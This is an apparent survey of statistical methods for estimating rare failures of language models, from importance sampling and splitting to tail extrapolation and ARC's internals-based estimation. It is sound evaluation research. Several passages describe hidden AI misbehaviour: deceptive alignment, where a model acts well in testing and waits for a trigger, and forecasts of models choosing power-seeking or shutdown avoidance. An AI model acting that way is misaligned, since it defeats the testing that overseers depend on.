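In the first row, reweighting gave a figure 77 times too low, and the upper end of its 95% interval was only 2% of the direct count. The batch didn't contain the programs that mattered, so neither the estimate nor the interval could reflect them. Extrapolation did better because it assumes only that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line, but in the fourth row that assumption made the estimate five times too high. A large gap between the two estimates is a warning, but it doesn't show which one to trust. The second column would show this, but a tester can't calculate it without the resource-intensive direct count. The direct counts are also flawed, because in the second and third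 rows every counted failure was a program that failed the benchmark's security test without showing any unsafe behaviour.

### Moving effort to promising partial answers

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw every token from the original model, so they need no proxy and no token ratios. Their method comes from molecular simulation and is a relative of splitting. It starts many answers at once, each with an equal share of a total weight of 1, and repeats three steps until they are complete:

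1. Extend every partial answer by a few tokens.
2. Group together the partial answers that seem about equally likely to end in failure.
3. Give each group the same number of places, fill them with random copies of its members, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.

Suppose there are 100 partial answers with a weight of 0.01 each, and four of them look promising. After the third step, 50 copies share the promising group's weight of 0.04, so each has a weight of 0.0008. If five of these copies end in failure and no others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups, but bad grouping makes it noisier.

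A poor choice of groups can make the estimate much noisier. In the main test, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories had to continue a story, and a toxic continuation counted as a failure. Each run used 14,336 samples. With random groups, the method was only 0.18 times as efficient as naive sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score of the text so far raised this to only 0.38, because the first few words rarely show where a story is going. The best version grouped continuations by the model's internal activity at first and by the toxicity score later, and was 2.16 times as efficient as naive sampling.

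That is a modest gain. The reference rate was 1.24 × 10^−5, and the best version's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.00 × 10^−5, so a single run was typically off by more than the rate itself. The average of 40 runs was within 4% of the reference, but this was partly luck, since the average had a standard error of about 25% and the reference came from only 13 failures in about a million samples. In the same test, the method of Angell and colleagues had a standard deviation of 3.72 × 10^−5, worse than the 2.94 × 10^−5 expected from naive sampling.

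In the three categories Liu and colleagues highlight, the reference failure rates for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%. The estimates varied about as much as naive estimates would have for the two more common failures, and less than half as much for the rarest, although five runs per category are too few to measure the variation well.

The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure widens after the test. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 × 10^−5 to 2.9 × 10^−4, and re-estimated the rate from the old samples. The versions that used internal activity gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate, while the proxy of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate 58% too low. A proxy tuned to one kind of failure may rarely produce the kinds added to the definition later.

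Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also use splitting, but they copy and vary a model's internal activations instead of partial answers.

### Rewriting an answer until its score is extreme

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt a method that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. The tester chooses a score φ(y), such as how hard a text is to read, and samples from a tilted distribution that favours high scores:

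p_λ(y) = e^(λφ(y)) p(y) / Z(λ)

The constant Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one, and a larger λ favours high scores more strongly. To sample from this distribution, the tester starts with any answer, cuts it at a random token and generates a new ending with the original model. The new version replaces the old one if it scores higher, and otherwise replaces it with probability e^(λ(φ_new − φ_old)). After many repetitions, the answers follow the tilted distribution.

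To get back to the original distribution, each answer counts with weight

p(y)/p_λ(y) = Z(λ) e^(−λφ(y))

The answer's probability cancels, so a long answer doesn't require multiplying many ratios together. The constants Z(λ) are unknown, but the tester can estimate them by running several values of λ and combining the overlapping samples. The rewriting is now the difficult step, because successive answers resemble each other and the process can get stuck before it reaches the rarest ones.

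Dorman and colleagues applied these methods to an eight-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it would write something very hard to read. Every completion was 100 tokens long and followed the same opening sentence. They generated about eight million completions, most of them partial rewrites, using as many tokens as 4.2 million naive samples would take. The lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* gives the probability of the rarest completions as one in a hundred trillion. Many of these were strings of repeated syllables to which the model nevertheless assigned fairly high probability.

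No one has confirmed a figure like that with an independent count. When Dorman and colleagues compared full runs with half-length ones, some estimates in the tail changed by nearly 100%. They consider those estimates accurate to within an order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues, who developed a rival method, ran the same sampler on events whose probabilities they knew. It was accurate for moderately rare events but never produced one with a probability below about 10^−5. They think the sampler has trouble reaching isolated kinds of failing text through small rewrites. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. The method needs a score that changes gradually, because a yes-or-no label such as "gave the instructions" doesn't measure how close a text is to failing.

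### What direct checks have confirmed

Yang and colleagues went furthest in checking very low probabilities. They trained proxies for GPT-2 Small and for a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, and most of the events they tested were the appearance of one chosen token within 50 tokens or fewer. Computing a reference probability for such an event takes little compute because every ordinary answer contributes to it, even if the token never appears. For each answer, the tester adds up the probabilities the model gave the token at each step up to its first appearance. The average of that sum over ordinary answers is exactly the probability of the event.

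For events with probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7 on GPT-2 Small, with 50 tokens, the method needed about 950 times less computation than naive sampling to get within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, including the computation used to train the proxy. The advantage was much smaller for harder events. When three chosen tokens had to appear in any order, the method needed 11 times less computation at a probability of 3.7 × 10^−6, and naive sampling needed less than the method at 8 × 10^−5 and above. The appearance of a token is also much simpler to define than a harmful answer.

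| Method | What the tester needs | How it tends to fail | Lowest rate checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights, a less safe proxy and a judge | The proxy rarely writes some kinds of failure | 10^−4, typically from one failure |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities from before and after fine-tuning | The log failure rate bends away from a straight line | A few in 100,000 |
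| Liu and colleagues | Partial answers to copy and a way to group them; internal activity for the best results | Early text doesn't show which answers will fail | About 10^−5, from 13 failures |
| Dorman and colleagues | Continuations of partial answers and a gradual score | Rewriting never reaches the failing text | Only as far as 4.2 million naive samples reach, with few in the tail |
| Yang and colleagues | Weights to train and a signal to guide training | Training concentrates on a few kinds of failure | 10^−9, for chosen tokens |

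An outside auditor with access only to a model's answers could use either Dorman and colleagues' method or the less accurate, score-only version of Liu and colleagues' method. Both would require the provider to let the auditor continue partial answers.

None of the five teams tested a multi-step agent, and Angell and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering. They show how to extend their formula to both cases, but the weight must then cover every token of the reasoning and every turn of the conversation, and the tester needs a model of how users reply. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens and the proxy has the same kind of irrelevant habit as in the earlier example, the proxy can shift the even choice from 50% to at most about 50.8% before the average squared weight reaches ten.

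Copying or rewriting partial runs avoids those products, but an agent changes files and accounts as it works, so the tester would have to restore them to the same state for every copy. The tester would also need an early sign that a run is heading for failure. Even in short stories, the toxicity score alone was too weak a sign to beat naive sampling.

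## The case for extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Even a precise measurement of one query's elicitation probability gives no information about queries outside the test. The riskiest of a billion real queries will almost certainly be riskier than the riskiest of a thousand test queries, and a developer needs to know by how much. Jones and colleagues estimate the difference from how the highest elicitation probabilities rise within the test. Their method relies on extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records.

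### How the largest value grows

The average of a sample settles down as the sample grows, but the largest value usually keeps rising. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of only three distributions after shifting and rescaling. The shape parameter ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out, which determines which of the three applies.

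| Limiting shape | ξ | Tail | Effect of ten times as many draws on the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0 | Thins roughly exponentially | Adds roughly the same amount each time |
| Fréchet | Above 0 | Thins more slowly, as a power of the value | Multiplies it by about 10^ξ |
| Weibull | Below 0 | Stops at a ceiling | Divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by about 10^\|ξ\| |

A related result covers every value above a high threshold u, and analysts mostly use this version to fit data. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the distribution. Among values above u, the share that exceed it by more than y is approximately

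(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale. When ξ is zero this becomes e^(−y/σ), and its logarithm is a straight line in y.

These results describe a limit, and a real sample may be far from it. The normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel class, but its tail thins slightly faster than an exponential one. Its one-in-100 value is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and its one-in-1,000 value is 3.09. A straight line through those two points, with probability on a log scale, puts the one-in-a-million value at 5.38. The true value is 4.75, and only about one draw in 27 million exceeds 5.38.

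### A line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues assume a Gumbel tail and forecast as follows:

1. Draw n test queries from the deployment distribution and measure the elicitation probability Q of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln Q).
3. Rank the scores, and treat the i-th highest as the score that a share i/(n + 1) of all queries exceed.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, using least squares: ln(share) = aψ + b.
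5. Extend the line to a share of 1/N, where N is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score there back with Q = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The double logarithm removes the ceiling at 1. A score can rise without limit, so the extended line never gives a probability above 100%.

Suppose the elicitation probability is 10^−4 for the one-in-100 query and 10^−3 for the one-in-1,000 query. Their scores are −ln(9.21) = −2.220 and −ln(6.91) = −1.933, so the score rises by 0.288 each time queries become ten times rarer. The one-in-a-million query is three such steps further on, so its score is −1.933 + 3 × 0.288 = −1.070, which converts back to an elicitation probability of about 5%.

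| How rare the query is | Forecast elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 in a million | 5.4% |
| 1 in a billion | 29% |

The argument for a Gumbel tail in particular is an analogy with how language models improve in training. In a well-known pattern, the logarithm of a model's average loss falls in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation used to train it. Jones and colleagues reason that picking the riskiest of N queries is also a kind of optimization, with N measuring the effort, so it may follow a similar line. This makes the assumption reasonable to try, but it still has to be tested against data.

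### Three quantities to forecast

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three things:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among N queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 50%. The tester finds the point where the line crosses τ and reads off how rare such queries are.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of N queries once. The tester simulates it by drawing elicitation probabilities from the test results and, beyond the highest of those, from the line.

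These measures can give very different impressions of the same model. On the line in the example, the worst of a million queries has about a 5% chance of a bad answer, and only about one query in 100 billion would fail more than half the time. Yet the riskiest 1% of queries produce about 5.4 failures per million queries overall, so a million queries have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one. Jones and colleagues also found high aggregate risk in their data, with no single query that reliably produced a bad answer.

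About 94% of those 5.4 failures come from queries more common than one in 100,000. So if the line is right, the failure rate depends mostly on a short extrapolation, and the far end of the line matters mainly for worst-query risk.

### How well the forecasts did

For the main test, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of dangerous chemical or biological information. Jones and colleagues gave these queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they used the tail of a normal curve fitted to all the scores, which amounts to a log-normal fit.

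| Worst-query risk | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The line was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average error fell from 2.0 to 1.3 powers of ten as the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 test queries. In their plain-language summary, Jones and colleagues highlight forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of which were within a factor of ten.

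The gap between the methods was wider for behaviour frequency, where the line was off by 0.8 powers of ten and the log-normal fit by 3.7. A small underestimate of the highest probabilities leads to a much larger underestimate of how often queries cross a high threshold. For aggregate risk, the line was off by 1.3 powers of ten and the log-normal fit by 2.5.

A second set of tests used ordinary instructions instead of attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself, under 100,000 system prompts. The line's forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Forecasts matter most when no test prompt has pushed that probability above 50%, and in those cases the errors were 14 points for the line and 18 for the log-normal fit. When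 Jones and colleagues averaged over ten questions at a time, the two methods were about equally accurate.

In most of the misuse tests, "elicitation probability" meant the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous fact, a probability that can be computed exactly. Harmful answers can be worded in many ways, so a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale word. Forecasts for the worst query were off by 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test.

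Sampling noise can also distort the extrapolation. Suppose every query has a 0.1% chance of producing a failure, and a tester samples 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries. About five queries will show two or more failures, so their measured failure rates will be at least twenty times too high, and a line fitted to the highest scores will mostly reflect chance. Importance sampling reduces this noise, and Angell and colleagues use estimates from it in a forecast of this kind, though their deployment set was little more than twice the size of their test set.

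None of these tests extrapolates across more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast requires a set of queries as large as the deployment it covers. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues suggest that this takes only slightly more extrapolation on logarithmic axes, but it's at least twice the longest distance they checked. They also drew their queries from a fixed source, whereas real attackers adapt.

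### The error that remains when the tail is straight

Jones and colleagues gave no uncertainty estimates with their forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors come from. They write the error in the highest forecast score as

forecast − actual = T + C − G + a remainder

T is noise from the particular sample, C comes from curvature in the tail, and G appears when deployment contains a rare, high-risk kind of query that the test lacks. The remainder is small for tails close to exponential, but for some other tail shapes it can be as large as the noise.

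Noise alone creates large uncertainty because ten scores determine a slope poorly. If the tail is exactly straight, even the most efficient estimate of the slope has a 95% interval of 0.57 to 2.19 times the estimate. Suppose the measured line in the worked example came from the top ten of 1,000 queries. If we treat the one-in-100 score as known, the interval is 0.8% to 48% for the one-in-a-million query and 5% to 89% for the one-in-a-billion query. The least-squares line is somewhat more uncertain because it uses the same ten scores less efficiently.

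The method also tends to over-predict. It places the highest of 1,000 scores at the one-in-1,001 mark, but that score's true rarity varies from sample to sample and averages about one in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. Lower scores are misplaced by less, so the fitted line is too steep. Fitting the shares to the scores, rather than the reverse, makes it steeper still.

Schwarzer and Niekum give an exact formula for the forecasts' upward bias, which grows with the length of the extrapolation. In the worked example with 1,000 test queries, the average forecast score for the one-in-a-million query corresponds to a probability of 13%, when the true value is 5%. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, where only about a third of the main forecasts were too low. Overestimating is the safer error, but a developer can't treat the bias as a safety margin, because the noise in a single forecast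 is usually larger than the bias.

Other ways of plotting the scores or reading the line remove the bias but not the random error. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's settings, with a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891, the typical error when the tail is straight is equivalent to misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of 25. Correcting the bias reduces that factor only to about 14.

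### Tails that bend

The forecast is too high if the tail thins faster than an exponential one, as in the normal example, and too low if it thins more slowly. Even a small bend in the line causes a large error when the line is extended a long way. The table changes only the shape parameter and keeps the worked example's one-in-100 query and the slope of its line at that point.

| ξ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
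|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.08% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| 0 | 0.10% | 5.4% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.13% | 25% | 94% |

The three tails are almost identical within the test. A tester with 1,000 queries could not tell 0.08% from 0.13% at the edge of the sample, but the forecasts for a billion queries range from a minor problem to near-certain failure.

Telling these shapes apart takes far more than ten scores. By the formula Zhou uses, the standard error of an estimated ξ near zero is about 1/√k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold. With ten scores it is 0.32, three times the difference between neighbouring rows of the table. Estimating ξ to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 384 scores, or 38,000 queries if the tail begins at the top 1%. A lower threshold gives more scores, but they are less extreme and may not follow the same curve.

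Zhou's experiments show how easily a small sample can mislead. They measured the toxicity of continuations written by open-weight models to test whether ξ could reveal differences that averages miss. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and every pilot result passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

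Even those larger estimates, around 0.9, were an artefact of the toxicity classifier's scale. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and scores bunched near 1 distort the fit. After Zhou stretched the scale to remove the upper limit, the estimates for four models ranged from 0.00 to −0.18. This is mildly encouraging for the method of Jones and colleagues, which also removes the upper limit by taking a double logarithm, although Zhou scored single answers rather than elicitation probabilities. For two of the four models, the interval was entirely below zero, which implies that a straight line would overshoot the tail.

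Zhou recommends choosing the checks before collecting the data. These include at least 500 scores above the threshold, a goodness-of-fit test, and an estimate of ξ that changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points. A line through ten scores falls far short of the first. The standard is meant for claims about ξ itself. A forecast over one or two orders of magnitude may not need it, but a forecast over six depends heavily on ξ.

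### When a risky group is missing from the test

A tail can pass all of those checks and still give a badly wrong forecast. Suppose one real query in 10,000 belongs to a group on which the model in the worked example fails half the time, perhaps because it uses an unusual encoding. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing the group entirely. If it does, the ten highest scores lie on the same line as before, and the forecast for the worst of a million queries is still 5%. But those million queries would include about 100 with an elicitation probability of 50%, which would add about 50 failures per million to the 5.4 that the line predicts.

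Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and shallow readings don't show where it starts.

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecaster can correct this from the test scores alone if scores on common queries carry little information about scores on rare ones. By the rule of three, a group of queries that is absent from n test queries could still make up about 3/n of deployment. If the model always fails on that group, the failure rate could also be about 3/n, which is the bound that extrapolation was supposed to improve on. Giving a lower figure requires assuming that no such group exists.

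Real conversations suggest that the assumption often fails. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they evaluated, which were Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example for the smallest Qwen3 model, extrapolating from 250 prompts to 2,050 gave a forecast that was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They chose that example for its large error, but the number of prompts increased less than tenfold.

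These results probably differ from the earlier ones because the prompts came from different sources. Jones and colleagues had one model write all the queries on a topic from a single set of instructions, so the queries resembled one another. Real users have many different purposes, and a few of them may account for the whole upper tail. The direction of the error also depends on what the tester measures. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the length of replies in WildChat instead, the forecasts were too high on average, and increasing the sample from 1,000 to 25,000 did not reduce the error to what a straight tail would give.

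The most persuasive evidence that a tail is regular enough to extrapolate is a successful forecast on the same kind of traffic. A developer with a million logged queries can forecast from random samples of 1,000 and check the results against the rest. This tests the extrapolation over three orders of magnitude on real queries, and it would expose any group of risky queries that makes up more than a few in a million. Jones and colleagues propose continuing after release, updating the forecast as real queries arrive. The method then works as an early warning, and each update has a shorter distance to extrapolate.

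### Training a model to have a predictable tail

The shape of the tail is a property of the model, so a developer can try to change it. Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They used the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error.

If done carelessly, this makes the model more dangerous, because a forecast that is too low can also become accurate when the test inputs become riskier. In one early run with a fixed split, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise an individual input's risk.

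In the first of the two main experiments, a small language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimized against that model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. In the second, an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids were full of traps. Schwarzer and Niekum compared their method with training that only reduced risk, and with correcting the forecast without changing the model. The table shows how many times smaller the squared error became on passwords and grids held out from training.

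| Method | Password game | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Training for predictability | about 60 | 14 |
| The same, plus a corrected forecast | about 75 | 52 |
| Training to reduce risk | under 6 | 15 |
| The same, plus a corrected forecast | under 6 | 26 |
| Corrected forecast alone | under 6 | 6 |

A 60-fold difference in squared error is about an eightfold difference in the error itself. On the grid, ordinary training did just as well until both methods received a corrected forecast.

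In the password game, both kinds of training also lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 powers of ten, a drop so large that an accurate forecast hardly matters. But that figure covers only the first word of the reply, and a model could lower it by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this with a larger model, sampling 8,064 longer replies before and after training. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained models in none. By the rule of three, that result bounds the leak rate for those prompts at one in 2,700 at best, so it can't confirm a drop anywhere near 40 powers of ten.

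A gentler version is designed to straighten the tail while changing the model as little as possible. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which means the error itself shrank by a factor of about 1.8. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. This improvement is modest, but it is the more relevant result for a developer who wants to forecast the risk of an existing model.

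The training also requires scoring deployment-sized sets of inputs, which the forecaster lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum's sets included the rare attacks and the trap-filled grids. A developer who has such a set can reuse the result of the training, for instance to forecast the risk for each new customer from a small sample of that customer's queries. But if a risky group is missing from both the sample and the training data, the procedure does nothing to bring its scores closer to the line.

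## The case for estimating failure from inside the model

Extrapolation can't account for a kind of query that is missing from the test, and importance sampling and splitting work only if their search finds the failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, argues in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that some failing inputs are too hard for any search to find, but that examining the model's internals might still reveal the risk.

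ARC's main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model with harmful aims behaves well during training and testing and waits for a chance to act on them. It might wait for a signal that testers can't produce, such as the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle. Testers would then have no hope of finding the failing input by searching. But the model must still have some way of recognising the signal, and an estimate based on its internals could take that into account. ARC thinks a rough estimate would be enough, because a deceptive model should fail much more often than a harmless one, even if both rates are tiny. A harmless model would almost never produce an elaborate harmful plan by accident, whereas a deceptive one would occasionally mistake a test for a real chance to act.

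ARC wants to estimate the probability of a failure that never occurs in testing by combining the probabilities of events that do. *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that flags an answer only if three conditions hold. Each holds once in a million answers, and the model's structure shows that they are independent, so the chance of a flagged answer is (10^−6)³, or 10^−18. Naive sampling would need 10^20 runs to estimate this to within 10%. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 300 million runs, none of which has to produce a flagged answer. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to multiplying the failure rates of redundant flight software.

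### A contest on small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with importance sampling. They used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal digits, Spanish tokens, and "He screamed:" followed by random capitals. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, so they knew the exact probability of every input. They counted a "failure" when the model output one chosen target token, which happens when that token has the highest logit (the score a model gives each possible next token).

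They ran each model on 2^32 (4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution and chose up to 256 targets with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They then used each method to estimate those probabilities with about 2^16 (65,536) model calls, too few for naive sampling to find most of the targets even once.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, and they differ in how they find inputs that produce the target:

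- Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) treats each position in the input separately. It makes a token more likely if, on average, that token raises the target's logit.
- Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk that changes one token at a time and favours whole inputs with a high target logit. It can therefore find tokens that matter only in combination.

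The other two use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a distribution to its internal activity or logits, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. The simpler method, Gaussian logit difference (GLD), fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other is quadratic logit decomposition (QLD).

### Recombining activations

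QLD works on the activation v, the list of 512 numbers from which the model computes its logits:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record v for each.
2. "Whiten" the activations, which means shifting and rescaling them so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. If μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix, the whitened activation is u = A^(−1)(v − μ), where AAᵀ = Σ.
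3. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the target token win, and call its direction d. If the activations were normally distributed, this vector would be the most likely one to produce the target.
4. Split each u into a part a along d and a remainder b at right angles to it. Whitening ensures that a and b are uncorrelated.
5. Pair every a with every b, which gives n² synthetic activations.
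6. Report the share of these that make the target win.

With 65,536 real activations, this gives 4.3 billion synthetic ones, as many as the inputs used to compute the reference answers. For each b, the values of a that work form a single interval, so the computer can sort the a's once and count how many fall inside the interval instead of checking every pair.

QLD's gain over naive sampling depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the failure. Suppose both parts are normally distributed and the failure has probability p = 10^−8. If they contribute equally, QLD needs roughly 1/√p samples, or 10,000, while naive sampling needs 100 million. If one part counts twice as much as the other, QLD needs about 28,000. If only one part matters, there is no gain.

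Pairing every a with every b treats the two parts as independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose a failure requires both parts to exceed a threshold, which each does once in a thousand inputs. QLD would estimate a failure rate of one in a million. But if the two parts always become large together, each with a random sign, they are still uncorrelated and the true rate is one in 2,000. If they never become large together, the true rate is zero.

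When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its score improved but levelled off at a worse value than importance sampling's. They attribute the remaining gap to QLD's independence assumption, because enough samples would have removed the error from an uneven split.

### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Squared error is an absolute measure, so if the true probability is 10^−9, it hardly penalises an estimate a thousand times too high. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

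p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the rule penalizes underestimates more. It is also a "proper" scoring rule, meaning an uncertain forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible.

Several methods often returned estimates of zero, which have an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve, ax^c + b, fitted to the true answers for other targets. The table gives the average loss after that adjustment. The baseline, which stands in for naive sampling, is the best single estimate to use for every target.

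| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single number | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best. Both families of methods beat the baseline, though GLD did so only barely, and QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. Importance sampling was still imprecise, since its loss of 1.48 is what an estimate about 11 times too high, or 4 times too low, would receive.

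ARC continued with activation extrapolation despite this result. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, its summary of the experiment, points out that a developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failing inputs and training on them, which developers already do. An estimate that needs no failing input would allow a new kind of training, but that training could also reward a model for breaking the estimator's assumptions instead of becoming safer. The developer would therefore need another way to check the result.

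### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu returned to the same models and inputs in July 2026, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They objected to the adjustment, because it uses the true answers, which a developer wouldn't have. Their scoring rule gives a finite penalty to an estimate of zero:

p^(α−2) × ∫ (from p to q) (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With ε = 0 and α = 2, the penalty is the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5, the penalty is nearly the same for underestimates and overestimates, about 3 when the estimate is off by a factor of ten and about 16 when it is off by a factor of a hundred.

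Their estimation method applies splitting to 2,000 whitened activations. Each round, it ranks them by how close the target comes to having the highest score, keeps about the top 40%, and varies copies of those with up to 900 small random steps. A probability of 10^−8 therefore takes about 20 rounds. The method judges which variations are plausible by assuming that each coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

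| Average loss, α = 1.5 | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Splitting on activations | 17 | 51 | 28 |

This reverses the original ranking, mainly because importance sampling often found no failing input and returned zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had worsened QLD's results. But a few very inaccurate estimates dominate these averages, and an estimate 250 times too high or too low would have a loss of 28.

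The ranking changes again when underestimates are penalized more than overestimates. With α = 2, QLD beats splitting on all three models, with a loss of 857 against 4,547 on the four-layer one. QLD usually overestimates, particularly for the rarest targets, which is the safer error for someone deciding whether to release a model. The reference answers for those targets are also imprecise. A probability of 10^−9 produces only about four hits in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the targets with the fewest hits, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently under the symmetric rule. Splitting kept its lead only when they gave extra weight to the rarest of the remaining targets.

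Splitting replaces QLD's independence assumption with an assumption about tails, and the results depend heavily on it. Parulekar and Liu tried several tail shapes on 12 targets with hexadecimal strings, the hardest inputs. With a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. Their standard setting produced one such estimate, and a still heavier tail produced none. A tester with no reference answers would not know which tail to choose.

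Splitting also takes much more computation than QLD, at 408 seconds per target on the two-layer model compared with 1.3. By the paper's operation counts, using splitting to estimate all 256 targets for one input distribution takes roughly half as much computation as the 4.3 billion samples behind the reference answers. Splitting would save more on rarer events, but nobody has reference answers for those.

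### The matching sampling principle

ARC has since moved to a more theoretical goal. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, for every type of network, some estimator can do at least as well as naive sampling by reasoning about the network's structure. The estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure, which may be about as long as the weights. If it has enough time for N runs of the network, its squared error must be at most

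(variance of the output) / N

which is the expected squared error of N random samples. An explanation could meet this requirement by simply containing the answer, so ARC requires the estimator to handle many randomly chosen versions of the question and meet the bound on average.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined but illustrates with an example. Suppose a crude analysis suggests that a network with n-bit inputs outputs 0 on average, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator tries. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n, because nothing in its analysis of the network's structure implies that the untested inputs behave like the tested ones. It could give 1 only with an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

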